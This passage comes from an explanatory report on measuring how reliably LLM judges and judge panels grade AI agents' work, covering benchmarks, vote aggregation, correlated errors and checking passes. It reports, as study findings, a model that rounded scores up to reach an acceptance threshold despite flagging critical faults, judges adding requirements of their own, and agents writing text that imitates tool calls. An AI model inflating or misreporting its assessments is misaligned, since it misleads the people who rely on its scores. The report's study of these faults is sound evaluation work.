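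Rules can also miss faults. In the simulated support desk, Mohammadi used eight rules that caught every fault of four types and none of the other two. The rules did not check the text of the reply, so an invented promise passed. They also missed agents that looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy. An additional rule that required a fixed sequence of steps caught all 50 of those faults, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed. Requiring a fixed sequence is therefore risky unless the procedure allows only one order.

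In *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, code checks the exact tool calls. One LLM judge receives the instructions, the transcript and the facts the code established, and decides whether the agent did what the caller needed. The benchmark withholds the code's verdicts so that the judge doesn't simply repeat them. Another judge rates the conduct of the call from the transcript alone, because knowing the intended outcome could bias the rating.

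### Reference answers and tools

LLM judges tend to be more lenient without a reference answer, but they can be too harsh if they treat the reference answer as complete. *NEIGHBOR* (2026) describes an agent that answers residents' questions about community services. For a question about a fee regulation, the reference answer gave no rates and referred to a separate pricing policy. Three versions of the agent all stated the same rates. An expert scored each answer 8 for avoiding fabricated information, but the LLM judge scored them 2 or 3 and marked the rates as invented. Across all the questions, the judge preferred a version that searched only documents to the full system, which the expert ranked first. The rater needs an explicit rule for how to score correct information that isn't in the reference answer.

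Tools let a rater look up such information, open files or run tests. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged agents' work from inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 941 decisions, it agreed with human judgments 96% of the time, with a kappa of 0.90 to 0.91. Two runs of the judge differed from each other about as often as either differed from the human verdicts. The agreement is strong, but it doesn't show how much the tools contributed. Tools should leave the evidence unchanged, because if one rater edits a file, the next will judge a different output. A checking pass can use similar tools to run tests that challenge a score.

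### RuVerBench

Earlier benchmarks of tool-using agents usually reported a judge's reliability as a single figure from a small sample, according to *AgentJudgeBench* (2026). *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger test, RuVerBench, with 2,458 instances. Each instance has an agent output, one criterion and a human label of met or not met. The outputs are research reports in 1,615 instances, averaging about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and coding trajectories of about 49,000 tokens in the other 843.

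Hired annotators and some of the researchers' own staff labelled every instance independently. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of instances, with a kappa of 0.808, and the researchers resolved the disagreements by rechecking the evidence. The work took about 500 hours. Before labelling began, the researchers removed criteria that were ambiguous or that annotators could not decide from the available evidence, so raters may do worse on an unfiltered rubric.

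In the coding trajectories, 83% of the criteria are met, so a rater that passed everything would be right 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, which gives such a rater only 0.50:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

For the invented data set, this is (0.95 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.875. RuVerBench calculates balanced accuracy separately for four categories of criteria in each domain, averages the results and multiplies by 100. These are the scores for the two human groups, measured against the final labels, and for six of the 18 models:

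| Rater | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal group | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The human average is 94.5 on reports and 90.5 on trajectories, so the best model was about level with people in each domain, although on trajectories it was well below the hired annotators. The comparison favours people because any verdict on which both groups agreed became the correct answer, even if both were wrong, and because the annotators had more detailed instructions than the models. For example, the annotators were told that planning to do something does not count as doing it, but the judges' prompt did not mention this. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) avoided this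 difference in instructions by giving its annotators exactly the prompts, criteria and database changes that its judge received.

Peng and colleagues found two common errors among LLM judges, which were accepting a partly satisfied criterion and adding a requirement of their own. As an example of the first, one criterion required a table to include a study's title and a particular statistical test, and Qwen3.5-27B marked it as met because the row contained other relevant details. As an example of the second, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer that correctly described a software filter because it did not explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard. The leading models also made different mistakes from one another, even when their overall scores were similar.

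The researchers then tested changes in prompt wording on a fifth of the benchmark with six models. On coding trajectories, telling the models to accept a criterion as met only if it was explicitly and completely satisfied raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Telling them to accept equivalent wording lowered five of the six scores. On research reports, neither instruction changed any score by more than 4 points. The coding part of this sample has only about 170 decisions, and probably around 30 unmet criteria, so small differences may be noise. Still, a prompt tuned for one model may not suit another.

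Asking the same model several times and taking the majority verdict helped a little. On coding trajectories, three votes raised scores by 0.4 to 3.3 points, and most of the benefit came within five votes. If each call is right with probability p and the calls are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Taking the majority of three independent votes from one model raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6% on a criterion the model usually judges correctly, but lowers it from 20% to 10.4% on one it usually gets wrong. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong in most calls on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and its overall score was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one. Votes from different models help only to the extent that the models make different errors.

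### One criterion or many per call

A separate call for each criterion is expensive, because the rater has to read the whole output again every time. Peng and colleagues found that judging up to four criteria together had small, mixed effects on research reports, and the largest loss was 6.5 points. On coding trajectories, judging five criteria per call lowered the scores of five of the six models by about 20 to 35 points. Formatting problems may explain part of this drop, since the researchers assigned random verdicts to answers their software could not read, but the result would be just as bad for anyone running such a pipeline.

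*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same choice on ordinary chatbot responses. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82.2% when it judged one criterion at a time and 70.4% when it judged the whole list. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 77.4% and 69.9%. The gap is probably smaller on typical criteria, because the benchmark includes only criteria on which four models had disagreed when judging whole lists.

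Judging criteria together can also make a verdict depend on the other criteria in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured this on HealthBench, with up to ten criteria per response. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict for 88.7% of the criteria whether it judged them alone or in a list, but every verdict stayed the same for only 36% of the responses. A few scattered changes are enough to produce this gap, since ten independent verdicts, each with an 88.7% chance of staying the same, would all do so only 30% of the time. Repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation did not cause the changes.

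The study's method is easy to copy. An evaluator takes outputs that a rater has already judged and makes four changes to the prompt:

- judge a criterion alone, then with the full list
- judge it in a small set, then in a larger one
- change the order of the criteria
- add criteria from an unrelated task

The verdict on the original criterion should stay the same each time. If it changes, human labels are still needed to decide which version is right.

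When every criterion needs a verdict, a separate call for each is the safer starting point for long trajectories. Batching is reasonable for short outputs if a sample shows that it doesn't change the verdicts. RAND found that putting the complete rubric in one prompt usually worked best, but its judges had to match an expert's overall score, so adding up separate verdicts could introduce errors of its own.

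### Reasons, citations and the option not to decide

Asking judges for reasons before the verdict raised balanced accuracy by 6.7 to 9.0 points in Pan and colleagues' tests. Different judges' scores were also closer together when the judges gave reasons and marked each item in a separate call. Three judges' scores for one model's responses ranged from 55% to 80% when they marked whole lists without reasons, and from 62% to 74% with separate calls and reasons.

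A rater's written reasoning does not always match its score. In preliminary tests for *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning frequently contradicted its score on one benchmark, so the researchers replaced it with Claude Opus 4.5. Evaluators can catch some errors by requiring the rater to cite specific messages. *MTVA-Bench* numbers the messages in a transcript and uses code to check that the cited messages exist. This check catches invented citations but not misreadings of real messages.

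Strict rules about evidence can also discard correct verdicts. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined a system that changed a judge's verdict to "not enough information" if the judge had not tied it properly to a passage. On one benchmark, these rules lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%. From the final results alone, the judge appeared too cautious. The researchers found the cause only by recording each verdict before and after applying the rules. A fact-checker may accept the lower accuracy because readers need a passage they can check, but should not attribute it to the judge.

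An "insufficient evidence" option lets the rater avoid guessing, but it makes the score harder to interpret. Suppose the panel in the invented data set had declined to decide 10 of the 100 cases, including 6 of its 11 errors. It would then agree with the experts on 85 of the remaining 90, so its accuracy would rise from 89% to 94% even though it made four fewer correct decisions. Evaluators should therefore report the share of cases decided alongside the accuracy, as Setia and colleagues do, and check where the abstentions fall. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), most of the LLM judges' abstentions were on one collection of dialogues, and nearly all of those concerned a single criterion, recovery from errors. That pattern suggests a problem with the criterion or the evidence.

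### When tool calls vanish before the rater sees them

Software converts an agent's log into text before a rater reads it, and this step can remove the action that the rater has to judge. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a fault in a pipeline that judged 60 steps from 30 trajectories. The software copied only the message text and missed the agents' tool calls, which were in a separate data field, so 53 of the 60 steps appeared blank.

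The pipeline's checks did not reveal this. Each file matched its recorded hash, but a matching hash only shows that the file has not changed since the hash was recorded. The judges' answers did not reliably reveal it either. Claude Opus 5 declined to decide in both runs on all 26 blank steps that contained an error. GPT-5.6 Luna called 20 of those steps wrong, but it also called 22 of the 27 blank steps that were correct wrong. After the researchers restored the missing calls, Claude Opus 5 flagged 20 of the 30 steps with errors, up from 2.

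Shortening a log can cause similar problems. In Im's experiments, a model checked some of the agents' database changes before they took effect, but it received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one episode, it rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the order's status, which began at character 950 of a tool result. A judge may also credit a tool call that was never made, since some agents write text that looks like one. The judge prompt in *ToolFailBench* (2026) therefore lists the actual calls in a separate section and tells the judge to rely only on that list.

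Xia and colleagues propose four tests that need no model calls. A small program takes the rater's place and records exactly what it receives.

1. **Missing content.** Create a step with no message text and one tool call. Confirm that the call's name, arguments and position reach the rater, and that hidden information such as the correct label does not.
2. **Weak checks.** Break each requirement deliberately and see whether the pipeline's checks notice. Both checkers in the study confirmed that every tool call had a result, but neither noticed a result without a call.
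3. **Ignored failures.** Make a required check fail and let the pipeline continue. Nothing from the failed run should reach the rater.
4. **Late changes.** Alter a file after it has passed the checks. The pipeline should refuse to use it.

The researchers added three safeguards and tested them on 19 constructed faults. The safeguards stopped 18 before the substitute program read anything, and the remaining fault was an old script that never ran. The researchers knew the code when they designed the faults, and all the faults came from one pipeline, so other teams will probably find different gaps. The test for missing content is the easiest to start with, because it requires only one artificial step and would have exposed the 53 blank steps.

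## Choosing the raters and combining their votes

A panel can be more accurate than a single rater because the majority outvotes individual mistakes. The Condorcet jury theorem (1785) shows that if every voter is right more often than wrong and the voters' errors are independent, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching certainty. If each rater is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three independent raters, 94.2% with five and 98.0% with nine. Real panels fall well short of these figures because LLMs often make the same mistakes.

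### What independence requires

To be independent, each rater must judge in its own call, seeing only the task, the rubric and the evidence, not the other raters' scores. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) point out in *RoPoLL* that methods in which judges debate or exchange scores make their verdicts dependent by design. An evaluator can keep the calls separate and the scores hidden by setting up the software correctly.

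Even then, the raters may make the same errors, and no software setting can prevent that. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may misread an ambiguous criterion in the same way.

The invented data set of 100 decisions can illustrate the damage from shared errors. Suppose three raters are each wrong on 20 decisions. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 10. Now suppose all three are wrong on the same 10 decisions, and each rater's other 10 errors fall at random among the remaining 90. The majority is then wrong on the 10 shared decisions and about 3 others, so its accuracy is about 87%. With five such raters, the majority would be wrong on about 11, the same number as the panel in the data set. Adding more such raters could not reduce the errors below 10, because every rater is wrong on the shared decisions.

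### The effective number of votes

A formula from survey statistics expresses how much the overlap costs:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between the errors of two raters. To calculate r for a pair, an evaluator marks each decision 1 if the rater was wrong and 0 if it was right, then correlates the two raters' marks. In the example above, any two raters are both wrong on about 11 of the 100 decisions, while independent raters would both be wrong on 4. The correlation is (0.11 − 0.04) / (0.20 × 0.80), or about 0.44, so the three raters have about 1.6 effective votes.

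The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k correlated errors leaves as much random variation as averaging a smaller number of independent ones, and that smaller number is the effective number of votes. Every vote counts in full if r is 0, and the whole panel counts as one vote if r is 1. For any r above 0, the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, however many raters the panel has.

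*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, measured an average error correlation of 0.53 between raters from the same model family and 0.34 between raters from different families. At those correlations, five raters from one family would have 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.53), or about 1.6, effective votes, and five from different families would have 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.34), or about 2.1.

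| Number of raters | One family (r = 0.53) | Different families (r = 0.34) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 1.9 | 2.9 |

Three raters from different families thus carry more information than nine from one family. However, the Amazon study used only one model per family, with three different prompts, so 0.53 is the correlation between versions of the same rater. Two different models from one company may be less correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.44 between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, compared with an average of 0.39 between models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so choosing raters from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will differ.

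The effective number of votes also doesn't predict accuracy. Five poor raters with unrelated errors have five effective votes, but together they may still be less accurate than one good rater.

### Panels that beat their best member

Verga and colleagues' 2024 panel consisted of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, its agreement with human graders, measured by kappa, was 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867. The best single member reached 0.749, 0.902 and 0.873, so the panel was slightly ahead on two sets and slightly behind on the third. The panel had a wider lead over the much larger GPT-4, which scored 0.627 on the first set, but much of that gap came from GPT-4's prompt. GPT-4 reached 0.725 when it was told not to overthink.

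Command R was the best panel member on one set and Haiku on the other two. A team that picked a single model in advance could easily have chosen the wrong one, while the panel was close to the best on all three sets.

Scarinci and colleagues found a larger gain. They used 21 raters, made from seven models with three prompts each, to decide whether the text of 12,726 product listings supported, contradicted or left open a stated attribute, such as the colour of a laptop stand. The average single rater was right 88.0% of the time and the best one 92.1%. The majority of all 21 was right about 95% of the time, even though the panel had only 2.6 effective votes.

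The study also found that, with the same number of calls, three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, while one model with three prompts was right 89.9% of the time on average.

The panel's lead over its best member is probably smaller than it appears, because the panel helped to decide which answers were correct. The program that generated the synthetic listings also labelled them. If the panel's majority agreed with a label, Scarinci and colleagues accepted it without review, which settled 88.9% of the cases. An expert decided the rest. An expert also checked 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12, and the researchers estimate that about 2% of all final labels are wrong. In nearly all of those errors, the panel's wrong answer is scored as correct, and any single rater that correctly disagreed is scored as wrong.

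### Nine raters with two effective votes

Kohli's study is the main evidence against panels. Nine models from seven families decided whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs from the MNLI dataset implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the most common one among 100 human annotators. The panel had 2.18 effective votes. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8% of the time.

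On three other sets, the best member did better than the panel:

| Data set | Panel majority | Best single rater |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better response) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Kohli also simulated nine raters with the same individual error patterns but independent votes. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time on MNLI, 22 percentage points more than the real panel. Sentence pairs that are hard for every rater explained only 7% to 14% of this gap when difficulty was measured by how much people disagreed about each pair. This measure would miss pairs that are easy for people and hard for LLMs.

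Unanimous votes were also less reliable than they would have been from independent raters, who would almost never all be wrong on the same sentence pair. The nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. Accuracy on the remaining pairs was 63.1%, so agreement was still informative.

Changing the prompts and settings made little difference. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the answers or raising the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

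### Why the studies disagree

The panels in the two 2026 studies had similar numbers of effective votes, yet one beat its best member by about three points and the other hardly at all. The tasks partly explain the difference. A listing that says "Silver Finish" is clear evidence of a product's colour. Kohli's sentence pairs had no evidence that clear, and a third of them came from the group that people disagreed about most.

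Differences in the raters' accuracy also matter. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 70%. Even if their errors are independent, the majority is right only 86.8% of the time, because the weaker raters sometimes outvote the stronger one. Something like this may have happened on SNLI, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 6.5 points more accurate than the panel it belonged to.

The conclusion also depends on what the panel is compared with. Kohli's raters were right on 67.5% of the MNLI pairs on average, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a member picked at random. A team without expert labels can't tell which member is best, so using a panel reduces its risk of relying on a bad one. A team that has labels should test every member and check whether the panel beats the best one before paying for the extra calls.

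None of these three studies tested agent work, and Kohli warns that errors may overlap to a different degree in code review or the evaluation of open-ended writing. Apollo Research (2026) offers more closely related evidence, from a comparison of how well models score the severity of coding agents' actions. Averaging two cheap models often beat a single run of an expensive one. The reference scores came from a pipeline of several models, so this result shows agreement with that pipeline, not with experts. The study also found that Anthropic's models gave very similar judgments. In RuVerBench, which does use human labels, leading models made different mistakes. That is a hopeful sign for panels, but the benchmark's repeated-vote test used only one model at a time.

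### Choosing the members

The most accurate individual models do not always make the best panel. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on the same three collections of language tasks and a set of online comments. Even all 32 together had only about two effective votes on the language tasks. The study also tried every possible panel of five and of seven models. In all eight comparisons, some panel was both more accurate and more diverse than the one made up of the top individual models.

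Replacing only one or two panel members raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, even though the removed models ranked among the top six and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. The removed models had mostly repeated the votes of other strong members. The gains are small, and the researchers selected and scored the panels on the same items, so some of the improvement may be luck.

A weak model can still be a useful rater if it does better than guessing. *SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2025) combined votes only after removing raters that did not. A reasonable procedure is to exclude such raters first, then compare the errors of the rest on work that experts have labelled. In Kohli's data, the estimate of effective votes stabilised at 200 to 300 items. A panel drawn from several model families also reduces the effect of self-preference, a rater's tendency to score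 its own family's output too generously.

Three raters are often enough. Acharya and colleagues tested panels of one to four raters and found that errors fell sharply as the panel grew to three, but adding a fourth made little difference.

### Majority, unanimity and veto

For met or not-met verdicts, the combining rule determines how the panel trades false passes against false fails. Suppose three independent raters each have the sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.80 from the invented data set, where 60 criteria are truly met and 40 are not. These are the expected errors:

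| Rule (invented data) | False passes, of 40 | False fails, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| One rater decides | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| At least two of three must pass it | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| All three must pass it | 0.3 | 8.6 |

Majority voting makes the fewest errors overall. Requiring a unanimous vote to pass a criterion nearly eliminates false passes but also fails many criteria that the work meets, which may be acceptable when the score is used to decide whether to deploy an agent. Both rules would be less reliable if the raters tended to make the same mistakes.

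A majority vote helps only when each rater is right more than half the time, and LLM raters may not be when the work is faulty. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a study from the National University of Singapore, 14 models assessed feedback on 366 faulty school programs. They recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but, according to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. Majority voting improved this only slightly, so the researchers proposed a minority veto, in which a few dissenting raters are enough to reject an output.

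In such cases, a veto should catch more faulty outputs than a majority vote. If three independent raters each catch 25% of the faulty outputs, a majority catches just 16%, fewer than one rater alone. Letting any single rater reject an output would catch 58%. But if each rater passes 96% of sound outputs, only 88% would pass all three. Whoever sets up a panel should therefore measure its raters' specificity before adopting a majority rule.

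The size of the majority can also help decide which items experts should review. Scarinci and colleagues' panel was right 98.8% of the time when more than 85% of the raters agreed, and 65.1% of the time when fewer than half chose the winning answer. Sending the second group to experts would mean reviewing only 1.4% of the listings. The 98.8% figure is inflated by the partly circular labels, and Kohli's results show that confident agreement can be wrong more often than this figure suggests.

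### Means and medians

When raters give numbers, the simplest way to combine them is to take the mean. This works best when each rater's errors are moderate and as likely to be too high as too low. A single faulty score can distort the mean. If two raters give a report 8 out of 10 and the software records the third rater's unreadable reply as 0, the mean is 5.3, while the median is still 8. When an odd number of raters vote met or not met, the median is the same as the majority verdict.

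Acharya and colleagues tested 13 open models and found that, on average, 0.6% of replies were unreadable on one data set and 3.4% on another. The figure reached 33% for the smallest model, Gemma 4B.

RoPoLL replaces the mean with the geometric median. This method treats each rater's scores on all qualities as one point and finds the position with the smallest total distance to those points. An ordinary median handles each quality separately, so it can miss a rater whose individual scores look plausible but whose combination of scores is odd. The geometric median assumes that fewer than half of the raters are faulty on any one item, so a panel of three can tolerate one faulty rater.

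In one test of the method, the researchers replaced 30% of the raters' results with random combinations of the lowest and highest scores. The panel's typical error on a scale from 0 to 4 was about 1.45 with the mean and 1.18 with the geometric median. When the replacements were all zeros, the difference was small. With no results replaced, the geometric median's error was usually about 1% higher than the mean's, and at worst 6.4% higher.

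The paper also reports errors hundreds of times smaller than those of the mean, but these results come from tests that injected scores far outside the permitted scale. A range check would reject such scores, and software can mark an unreadable reply as missing and ask again. Robust estimation is more useful for faults that look like ordinary scores. It does not protect against shared errors, because if two of three raters make the same mistake, any median will reflect it.

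### Weighting the better raters

Weighted voting gives accurate raters more influence. If errors are independent and each rater is equally accurate on met and unmet criteria, the best weight for a rater with accuracy p is the logarithm of its odds of being right:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rater that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. Two of the weaker raters have a combined weight of only 1.70, so they can no longer outvote the stronger one. The panel of three from the earlier example would then always follow its best member and be right 90% of the time instead of 86.8%.

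The weights can come from expert labels, but some methods don't need them. The best known, Dawid–Skene, starts with a guess at the correct verdicts, such as the majority's. It estimates each rater's error rates from that guess, uses the rates to recalculate the verdicts, and repeats both steps until the results settle. SkillAggregation, by Sun and colleagues, adds a small language model that reads each item, so the result depends on the content as well as the votes. In their study, both methods beat majority voting on all three tasks with panels of up to ten small models.

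Kohli found much less benefit. Weighting raters by accuracy added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other datasets. Dawid–Skene gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI but lost 1.3 on MNLI. SkillAggregation and Dawid–Skene assume that raters err independently. When several raters share a mistake, Dawid–Skene can overestimate their accuracy because they agree, and give them even more influence.

Kohli's weights also favored the more accurate raters only slightly. Each rater's weight was its accuracy, so a rater at 84% counted 1.2 times as much as one at 70%. With the logarithmic formula, it would have counted about twice as much.

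### Discounting raters that vote alike

Amazon researchers developed a method that estimates the overlap between raters and corrects for it. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists use for magnets, in which neighbouring particles tend to line up. For each possible true verdict, the probability of a particular set of votes is proportional to

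exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

Jⱼ is 1 if rater j votes "met" and 0 if "not met". hⱼ describes how readily rater j votes "met", and Wⱼₖ describes how strongly raters j and k tend to vote "met" together. The second sum covers every pair of raters.

The method needs no expert labels. Like Dawid–Skene, it alternates between estimating the correct verdicts and estimating the raters' habits, but it also learns the links between pairs of raters. In the simpler version, the links are the same whether or not a criterion is truly met, and the result is a weighted vote that counts redundant agreement less. The more flexible version lets the links depend on whether the criterion is met, so the pattern of agreement can also be evidence of the correct verdict. For example, raters may agree broadly on clear cases and split into recurring groups on doubtful ones.

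Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* gives the accuracy of the best version with ten raters:

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted majority | Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a retrieved passage relevant? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Is a summary correct? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

These gains are much larger than those Kohli got from a different correlation-based method, which raised accuracy by 1.4 points on RewardBench and lowered it by 2.5 on AlphaNLI. Kohli concluded that no weighting scheme can make up for correlated raters, but the data don't support a claim that strong. All nine raters were wrong on only 5.1% of the MNLI pairs, so a rule that always picked a correct rater when there was one could have reached about 95% accuracy, though it is hard to learn which raters to trust.

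The Amazon results mainly compare discounting with other voting rules, so they do not show whether it beats the best single rater. The method also needs many votes. With ten raters, the flexible version must estimate 110 values of h and W, and the researchers used between 1,000 and 3,000 items per task in their six-rater tests. Each task asked the same question about every item. An agent evaluation with a different rubric for every task may have thousands of criterion decisions, but the raters' habits may vary across them.

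### Repeated samples from one model

Running the same rater several times is easier than assembling a panel, and it reduces random variation. *Rating Roulette* (2025) shows that LLM judges can give different ratings in response to the same prompt. Averaging the runs brings the result closer to the rating the model would give on average, but that rating can still be wrong.

Suppose a rater overrates an agent's reports by 6 points out of 100 on average, and its scores also vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 6. The typical error of a single run is √(6² + 6²), or 8.5 points. Averaging four runs halves the random part, which lowers the error to √(6² + 3²), or 6.7. Even averaging a thousand runs would leave an error of about 6. Averaging in a second model that underrates the same reports by 2 points would reduce the bias from 6 points to 2, but a second model that also overrates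 them by 6 would leave it unchanged.

Changing the prompt between runs varies the votes somewhat more. In the Amazon product study, using three prompts instead of one raised a model's average accuracy from 88.0% to 89.9%. Three different models with one prompt each achieved higher accuracy than that. A team with a fixed budget should therefore spend it first on competent raters that make different errors, and repeat calls only for raters whose verdicts change noticeably from run to run.

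## Adding a pass that tries to refute the scores

Extra votes rarely correct a mistake that the raters share, so some evaluators add a checking pass that looks for evidence against the panel's verdicts. These passes differ in what the checker sees, who bears the burden of proof, what happens when evidence is missing, and who makes the final decision.

### What separates a check from another vote

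A checker tests a specific claim against evidence and can change the verdict, so a new role name alone does not make a rater a checker. You et al. exclude systems whose evaluators have different personas but all do the same overall scoring task.

A second judge can also miss errors because it reads the same evidence as the first. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026), a code analyser extracted evidence from each run, and GPT-5.2 applied the rubric to it. As an audit, GPT-5.4 rescored 207 runs from the same extracted evidence and gave the same score in 79% of them. An error in that evidence would have misled both judges, so the audit tested only how they applied the rubric.

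*From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), which grades agents' physics research, separates grading from checking more clearly. The first grader sees no earlier assessment. A reviewer then receives the first grader's assessment and the evidence, but may not treat the grade itself as evidence. Graders may draw their own plot to check whether a result is real, but may not credit the agent for a plot it left out. Without this rule, a checker with good tools could end up repairing the work it is supposed to judge.

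### The effect on the invented panel

The panel in the invented data set marked 65 criteria as met, 57 of them correctly and 8 wrongly. Suppose a checking pass challenges all 65 and overturns 5 of the 8 wrong marks, but also 3 of the 57 correct ones.

| Invented data | Panel alone | Passes challenged | Passes and fails challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passes | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| False fails | 3 | 6 | 4 |
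| Agreement with experts | 89% | 91% | 91% |
| Kappa | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Reported score (true score 60%) | 65% | 57% | 61% |

Challenging the "met" verdicts raises agreement and kappa, but the score goes from 5 points too high to 3 points too low. A pass that can only change "met" to "not met" lowers the score with every successful challenge, whether or not the challenge is right, so a lower score is not evidence that the check works. *RubricCraft* makes the same point about repairing rubrics: if pass rates fall afterwards, the drop most naturally means that grading became stricter, not more accurate. On criteria with negative points, where "met" means that a fault is present, the same pass would raise the score.

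The last column adds challenges to the panel's 35 fails, with about the same success rates. The pass corrects 2 of the 3 false fails and wrongly reverses 2 of the 32 correct ones. These changes leave agreement unchanged but bring the score to within a point of the true score.

A checking pass raises agreement with expert review only if more than half of its changes are right. That depends on the panel as well as the checker, so a checker that helps an error-prone panel can harm a more accurate one. If the panel had given only 4 wrong passing verdicts alongside its 57 correct ones, the same checker would on average have corrected 2.5 verdicts and wrongly overturned 3.

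Challenging only passing scores also shifts errors from weak agents to strong ones. It lowers the invented panel's sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.90 and raises its specificity from 0.80 to 0.925. A weak agent that truly met 20 of 100 criteria would then score 24% instead of 35%. A strong agent that met 90 would score about 82% instead of 87.5%, further from the true 90%. Evaluators with enough expert labels can correct for these biases.

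### A sceptic for each awarded criterion

In the simplest design, one model argues against each favourable judgment and another decides. *MADRAG* (2026) uses this design to score essays. For each quality in the rubric, an advocate describes the essay's strengths, a sceptic describes its weaknesses, citing excerpts, and a judge gives the score. The sceptic may not propose a score or mention anything positive. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), the sceptic also reads the advocate's argument, so it can dispute specific claims.

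*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes a stricter division of labour for reviewing software. An examiner first records the facts without commenting on quality. An advocate then defends the work, and a challenger looks for defects such as discarded errors. The challenger must prove that a defect exists but does not decide whether it matters, because that decision tends to introduce leniency. An adjudicator checks each defect against the record, weighs both arguments and gives the verdict. The adjudicator drops a speculative objection if the advocate can point to real test coverage.

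Finding a fault does not guarantee a lower score. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes a model that audited research packages with planted faults. The model flagged one type of fault as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but did not lower the score as far as the rubric required. In 17 of the 23 packages, it rounded the overall average up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. The paper suggests that models should report findings and leave the verdict to a fixed rule. For yes/no criteria, the rule could be to fail a criterion whenever the checker confirms a defect that contradicts it.

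A sceptic can also reject faulty work for the wrong reason. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models reviewed answers, some of which relied on a clause that was no longer in force. Qwen2.5 14B objected to 62% of the faulty answers and Gemma to 76%, but they identified the clause as out of force in only 33% and 24%. The models also objected to many of the matching correct answers. The reasons were scored automatically, though, and a human annotator agreed with that scoring on only 35 of 50 replies.

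### A sceptic, a defender and a domain reviewer

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested a panel of three GPT-5.5 Chat agents that decided whether a text supported a claim. The sceptic looked for contradictions and unsupported details. The advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences as support. The domain expert checked whether the text covered the names, quantities and relations in the claim. All three read the same text and judged independently, then saw one another's arguments and could change their verdicts. Ordinary code combined the final verdicts, mainly by these rules, in this order:

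1. If at least two agents find the claim supported, the verdict is "supported".
2. If at least two find it unsupported, the verdict is "unsupported".
3. If there is no majority and the sceptic objects, the verdict is "unsupported".
4. Otherwise, the panel abstains, which counts as an error.

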